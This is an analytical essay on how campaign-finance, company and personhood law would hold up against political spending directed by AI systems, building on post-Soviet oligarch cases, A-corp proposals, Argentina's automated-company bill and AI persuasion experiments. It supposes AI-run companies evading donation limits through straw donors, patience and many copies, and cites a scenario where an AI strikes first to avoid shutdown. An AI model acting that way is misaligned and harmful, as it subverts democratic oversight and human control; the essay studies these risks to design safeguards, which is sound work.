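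Russian bankruptcy cases after 1998 show why buying political support can carry a high risk. *Are Russian Commercial Courts Biased?*, by Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, found that judges applying a new bankruptcy law ordered more reorganizations where the governor was popular or on bad terms with the federal government, even after accounting for firms' finances and the quality of the courts. The outcome of a firm's case therefore depended partly on regional politics, and an owner who had bought one governor's support could lose the benefits under the next.

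Guriev and Rachinsky describe how Russia's main business association lobbied for a competent judiciary after the oligarchs took it over in 2000. But it was most successful in lowering taxes, freeing the movement of money across borders and promoting land reform. Honest courts would have been a mixed benefit to the oligarchs, because they would protect smaller competitors from the oligarchs as well as oligarchs from the president. Many owners instead moved money abroad or looked for foreign partners, whose property the state would find harder to seize.

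No study has measured both the price of favors and how long they last in enough countries to test this trade-off. The cases of Gusinsky, Khodorkovsky and Kolomoisky support it, but they are the most famous failures, and many less well-known buyers may have kept the favors they paid for.

### Which missing institutions mattered

Russia and Ukraine lacked many effective institutions, but the evidence does not justify blaming every one of these gaps. The table separates the gaps that comparative evidence supports as explanations from those with weaker support and those for which we know only that the institution was absent or ineffective.

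| Institution | What to check | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent media and transparent government | Can most voters learn what officials do for business? | Supported: regions with more of both had fewer businessman candidates and enforced deregulation better |
| Courts independent of politicians | Do similar firms get similar rulings under different governors? | Partly supported: politics affected bankruptcy cases, but nobody tested the effect of better courts on the price of favors |
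| Limits on every kind of favor to named firms | Do subsidies rise when tax breaks fall? | Partly supported: capture hurt unconnected firms, but banning one kind of favor didn't reduce the total |
| Open auctions of state property | Did the seller reject higher bids? | One good example, Svyazinvest |
| Realistic spending limits and a regulator that enforces them | Do reported costs match visible campaigning? | Absent; no test in either country |
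| Prosecutors who can charge deputies | Who has to approve a case? | Absent in Ukraine until 2020; no good test yet |

In *Deregulation of Business*, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya (2007) studied Russian reforms from 2001 to 2004 that made it easier to register and license a firm and limited inspections. The reforms worked better in regions with a powerful industrial lobby. This suggests that organized wealth can help enforce a rule it wants, so a reform that some of the rich need for their own protection has a better chance of lasting than one they all oppose.

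## Which rules would hold against wealth held by AI systems

Most of the rules described so far assume that the buyer of power is a person, or a company that people control. Some would fail against wealth held by AI systems, while others would work better than they do against an oligarch. For example, Mikhail Khodorkovsky could build an oil fortune because Russian law let him own shares, and the state could end his influence by imprisoning him, but an AI system can't own shares or be imprisoned.

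### Can an AI system own money?

An entity needs legal personality to own property, make contracts or sue in its own name. British, Canadian and American law give this status to people and companies, but not to AI systems.

An AI system can still control money it doesn't own. Any person or program that has the secret key to a bitcoin wallet can spend what is in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, though the chatbot's maker kept control of the wallet. Money that an AI system controls this way is insecure, because the system couldn't sue a thief to get it back. It also couldn't open a bank account in its own name. To spend a large sum on politics, it would need a person or a company to hold the money.

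Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar bill in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. A proposal in Kentucky would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

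Laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems would barely affect political spending. The Idaho statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, but does not change the legal status of existing corporations. An AI system that directed an Idaho company could still act through the company, which is a legal person. An Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from being managers or owning property, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. But a company would probably comply with the bill if a human manager approved everything the AI system recommended.

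### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to make it easier for AI to run companies. In June 2026 he announced a bill to create "non-human corporations", in which AI agents would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments".

The bill itself is more modest. The broadcaster CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it and would be liable for any damage its AI caused. The company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains, and the AI system wouldn't become a legal person. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* reports that the company's name would have to include the word "Automatizada" (automated), so that others would know they were dealing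 with an automated company.

The bill would also recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on rules written into software. Human shareholders would be optional, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a DAO would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It is less clear how much control people would keep afterwards. iProfesional cites researchers at the University of Buenos Aires who found that the bill's original text let AI agents sit on company boards.

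Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso* reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that legal personality could let AI agents operate in financial and political systems without a direct chain of responsibility. The government replies that legal status would make AI-run companies subject to regulation, seizure and dissolution. This is a good answer while the company still has money, since a court can take its assets without finding a guilty person, but a poor one if the company has already spent everything on an election.

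The academic proposal behind the bill dealt with this problem better. According to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, it included insurance, a human committee that shared liability and an off switch for the system. An AI expert whom Pessarini quotes says the bill specifies none of them.

The bill reached the Senate on 1 June and was still in committee in late September. Senators from several parties had said privately that they would not support automated companies. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, promised changes that would make people responsible for them. More than 30 organizations have since asked her to remove automated companies and DAOs from the bill, and C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* reported that her changes had not appeared. Congress's ordinary session was due to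 end on 30 November. El Litoral's *Del Senado a Diputados* explains that any later debate requires an extension or a special session, for which the government would set the agenda.

### Human owners and AI managers

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a different kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and sue, but it would have to disclose its owners.

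The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate that lets it act for the company. The manager could pass narrower permissions to other AI agents, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the certificate before making a payment and refuse any payment the certificate didn't cover.

Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp, a company run by AI systems, for cases where a court may be unable to identify the system that caused a harm because AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. The court could fine the company whichever system had acted. The fine should also influence the systems that run it, because they need money for computing power whatever their goals are.

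This design would let an election regulator see immediately whether a company's owners were citizens. A legislature could also prohibit A-corp certificates from covering political gifts, and banks would then block such gifts before any money moved.

The owner could legally take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it, but his control could still become a formality. Arbel and colleagues suggest that if the company is doing well, he might prefer to let its AI systems use some of the money for their own goals, as a kind of salary. The AI systems would then hold wealth in a human's name.

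Company law already requires some human involvement. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. But Wyoming and Tennessee recognize decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), and Tennessee allows an algorithm to govern them even though it denies personhood to AI systems. Some legal scholars also argue that software can already control certain American companies through private agreements.

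### Spending 100 million dollars in three countries

Suppose an AI system runs a profitable company and directs 100 million dollars towards helping one party. The company operates from the country where it spends the money, and its only owner is a citizen who lives there and approves whatever the system proposes. The sum is C$100 million in Canada, US$100 million in the United States, and £75 million (roughly US$100 million) in Britain.

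In Canada, the company can't give the party anything, because only individuals can donate. As a third party, it can spend at most C$1.89 million, or 1.9% of its money, around a scheduled election (C$630,000 during the election period and C$1.26 million in the summer before).

To get the full C$100 million to the party, it would have to find people willing to donate in their own names and then repay them, which is illegal. If each gave the maximum of C$1,775 to the party, it would need 56,338 people. If each also gave C$1,775 to the party's candidates and local associations, it would need 28,169. The donations that SNC-Lavalin repaid came to only about C$118,000.

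If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of reporting the scheme, and they decide independently, the chance that it stays secret is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose only one in 10,000 people recruited to pass on donations would report the scheme. Passing on C$1 million would take 282 people, and the scheme would have a 97% chance of staying secret. Passing on C$100 million would take about 100 times as many people, and the chance would fall to 6%. A low donation limit therefore works much better against huge sums than against modest ones.

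In Britain, the company can currently give the party all £75 million, slightly more than the £72 million that Reform UK received in one weekend. The Companies Act 2006 requires shareholders to approve political gifts above £5,000 a year, but this company's only shareholder always agrees. The tests planned under the Representation of the People Bill would bar donations from a company without human owners, but not from this one if its profits over the previous five years were large enough.

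In the United States, the company can't give to federal candidates or national parties, but it can give all $100 million to super PACs or spend it on its own advertisements. An AI system isn't a national of any country, so the ban on foreign nationals taking part in such decisions may not apply to it unless a foreign person or company controls it. Even under Montana's proposed law, the owner could take the money as a dividend and spend it himself.

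| | Canada | Britain now | Britain under the planned tests | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to the party | None | £75 million | Up to £75 million, if profits allow | None to the national party |
| Independent campaigning | C$1.89 million around a scheduled election | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | US$100 million |
| Share of the money it can legally use | 1.9% | 100% | Up to 100% | 100% |
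| People whose help it needs to use all of it | 28,169 donors, illegally | The owner | The owner | The owner |

The Canadian company still has about C$98 million for lobbying, research institutes, buying media or campaigning before the limits begin. If a dollar spent this way buys a quarter as much influence as a dollar given to the party, as in the invented example at the start, the company gets about 25% of the influence it wanted. Canada's rules therefore make AI-held wealth much less useful in politics, though it can still do harm.

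### How an AI system differs from a rich donor

If an ordinary billionaire owned the same company and made all its decisions, replacing him with an AI system would change how well the rules work in the five ways listed in the table.

| Difference | Rules it strengthens | Rules it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| It has no vote or citizenship | Limits on who may donate | Bans on foreign donors, which look for a foreign person or company |
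| It doesn't fear prison | None | Criminal penalties, except against its human helpers |
| It can be patient | None | Annual donation limits and short limits on spending |
| It can run as many copies | None | Limits on each donor or third party |
| It depends on human intermediaries | Low donation limits, bank checks and criminal penalties for helpers | None |

Waiting helps most against limits that renew every year. If the Canadian company spread its illegal scheme over ten years, it would need about 2,800 people instead of 28,169, though each would have ten years to report it. Its fortune could also grow, since C$100 million becomes C$432 million after 30 years at 5% a year. A rich person can wait too, but he will eventually die, and his heirs may support another party.

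Copies of an AI system are a problem for any limit that applies to each organization separately. If 53 companies each spent the C$1.89 million that Canada allows one third party, they would spend C$100 million in total. The ban on collusion between third parties might not stop them, because copies of one AI system could all choose to support the same party without communicating. The law could deal with this by counting all companies with the same owner as one third party, if the regulator can find out who owns them.

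As long as an AI system needs people to sign documents, open accounts and serve as directors, the threat of prison can deter them even if it doesn't deter the system. But the system could give each person too small a task to understand the whole scheme, so the law should make at least one person responsible for knowing where a company's political money goes. Seizure, which worked against Russian oligarchs, would still work against the system itself, because it can't pay for computing power without money.

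### Influence that hardly costs anything

Limits on money can control political influence only if influence costs money. A campaign normally has to pay for advertising, staff and canvassers. If AI systems could do the same work for almost nothing, a campaign could stay within its spending limit and still reach every voter.

The best evidence that AI systems could do some of this work comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after chatting with either a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. They weren't told which it was. Other participants talked to a chatbot about something unrelated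 to politics, to show how much opinions would have changed anyway.

The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance to win. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
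| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

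In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6p on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3p. AI persuasion can therefore change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

But most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore have to talk to voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The experiments also didn't measure votes.

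A spending limit could restrict a campaign much less if AI made persuasion cheaper. The British candidate's canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33, and the £9,800 she had left under her limit would pay for 300. If an AI conversation cost 10p, which is only an assumption, she could afford 98,000, more than one for each of her 74,000 voters.

Getting voters to take part would be much harder. Participants in the experiments earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. At that rate, the candidate could afford only about 3,400 conversations, and paying voters might break the law against bribing them. Most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger for free. They may do so with a chatbot they already use, so the companies that run popular chatbots could have more influence than any campaign that pays for a chatbot.

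Election law could count AI labor, but at a very low price. British, Canadian and American rules exempt volunteers' time, but these exemptions cover work by people, so an AI service given to a campaign should count as a gift at its market price. If that price is 10p a conversation, a campaign could talk to its whole constituency and report a cost of £7,400, even with honest reporting and perfect enforcement.

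A limit could instead cover the activity itself, such as the number of automated conversations a campaign may start or the length of its messages. The experiments suggest that slowing AI systems to human speed would remove most of their advantage. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts. Labels that identify AI messages would be easier to require, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research finding no sign that labels make messages less persuasive.

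Cheap persuasion could also make wealth less important. If a poor candidate and a rich one can both talk to every voter for £7,400, the rich one gains little from the extra money. This would mainly help candidates who can reach voters, and it would help less if one side had a much better AI system than the other.

### Which rules would hold best

The table ranks the main rules from strongest to weakest against AI-held wealth. The ranking is an inference from how the rules work and from the cases above, since no study has tested them against an AI system. It assumes that AI systems can't vote and that they still need people to act for them.

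| Rank | Rule | Why it would or wouldn't hold | What would weaken it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low donation limits, with only citizens and residents allowed to give | Moving a large sum takes thousands of people | Letting companies donate |
| 2 | Several independent veto players and a professional civil service | Each can refuse, and money can't replace their consent | AI-held wealth that only needs to block new laws |
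| 3 | Disclosure of true owners, with power to freeze money | It works even if nobody fears prison | Owners who approve everything |
| 4 | Limits on total campaign spending | They apply to money from any source | AI labor that costs almost nothing |
| 5 | Profit and ownership tests for company donations | They stop shell companies and companies without owners | A profitable company with an obedient owner |
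| 6 | Fines and prison | They deter human helpers, but hardly affect a patient system with plenty of money | Helpers who don't know what they are part of |
| 7 | Bans on AI personhood | They leave companies free to act | They are already easy to avoid |

The ranking of spending limits is the least certain. If AI persuasion works much less well in real campaigns than in experiments, money will remain necessary, and spending limits would move up to second. If it works as well in campaigns as in experiments, and voters are willing to talk to AI systems, spending limits could fall below the tests for companies.

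Veto players, whose consent is needed to change the law, rank high only against buyers who need new laws. They also make it cheaper to block new regulation, which helps an AI-run company that already has what it wants. A country that expects to need new rules for AI systems therefore has a good reason to pass them before much wealth depends on not having them.

### Property rights and peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that keeping property from AI systems could be more dangerous than letting them own it. In their scenario, people would have reason to shut down a powerful AI system whose goals conflict with theirs, and the system would have reason to attack first. If it could own property, make contracts and sue for harm, both sides could gain more from trade than from conflict, and each would have something to lose.

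Suppose trade is worth $1 billion a year to an AI system that discounts future income at 5% a year. Peace is then worth $20 billion to it. If an attack would gain it $30 billion but has only a 50% chance of success, the attack is worth $15 billion, so the system does better by trading. At an 80% chance, the attack is worth $24 billion, and trade is no longer enough to keep the peace. These numbers are invented, but they show why the argument depends on the AI system not becoming too powerful.

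An AI system that used its property to weaken regulators or put its allies in office would have a better chance of winning a later conflict. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires that AI systems be able to own and trade property, but not that they be able to pay for elections. A country could therefore accept the argument and still keep AI money out of politics. Canada already lets companies own almost anything but bars them from donating to political parties.

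Arbel and colleagues, who include Salib and Goldstein, also answer the worry that A-corps would gradually take control of the economy. They think that without A-corps, much of the income from automation would go to a few AI companies. A government could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and people could still vote for stricter rules.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough to keep states serving their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that states do this partly because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of this work, a government could get its revenue and security without its people, and would have less reason to listen to them. This could happen even if no AI system broke the law or attacked anyone, and even if people still owned every company.

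In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, political power comes from both formal rights and the ability to organize. Suppose citizens' organizing power is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, democracy gives them another 20, and wealthy interests have bought 60. The wealthy win when citizens' organizing power is below 40, which happens 40% of the time. If automation makes strikes and tax revolts half as effective, while voting rights and spending by the wealthy stay the same, organizing power ranges only from 0 to 50 and the wealthy win 80% of the time.

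Countries that depend on oil revenue give this argument some support, because many of their governments rely little on taxing citizens and aren't democratic. Norway is an important exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its experience suggests that good institutions, if they are in place first, can survive when a state needs its people's taxes less. But Norway still needed people to work, serve in its army and run its government, so it is only a partial test of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.
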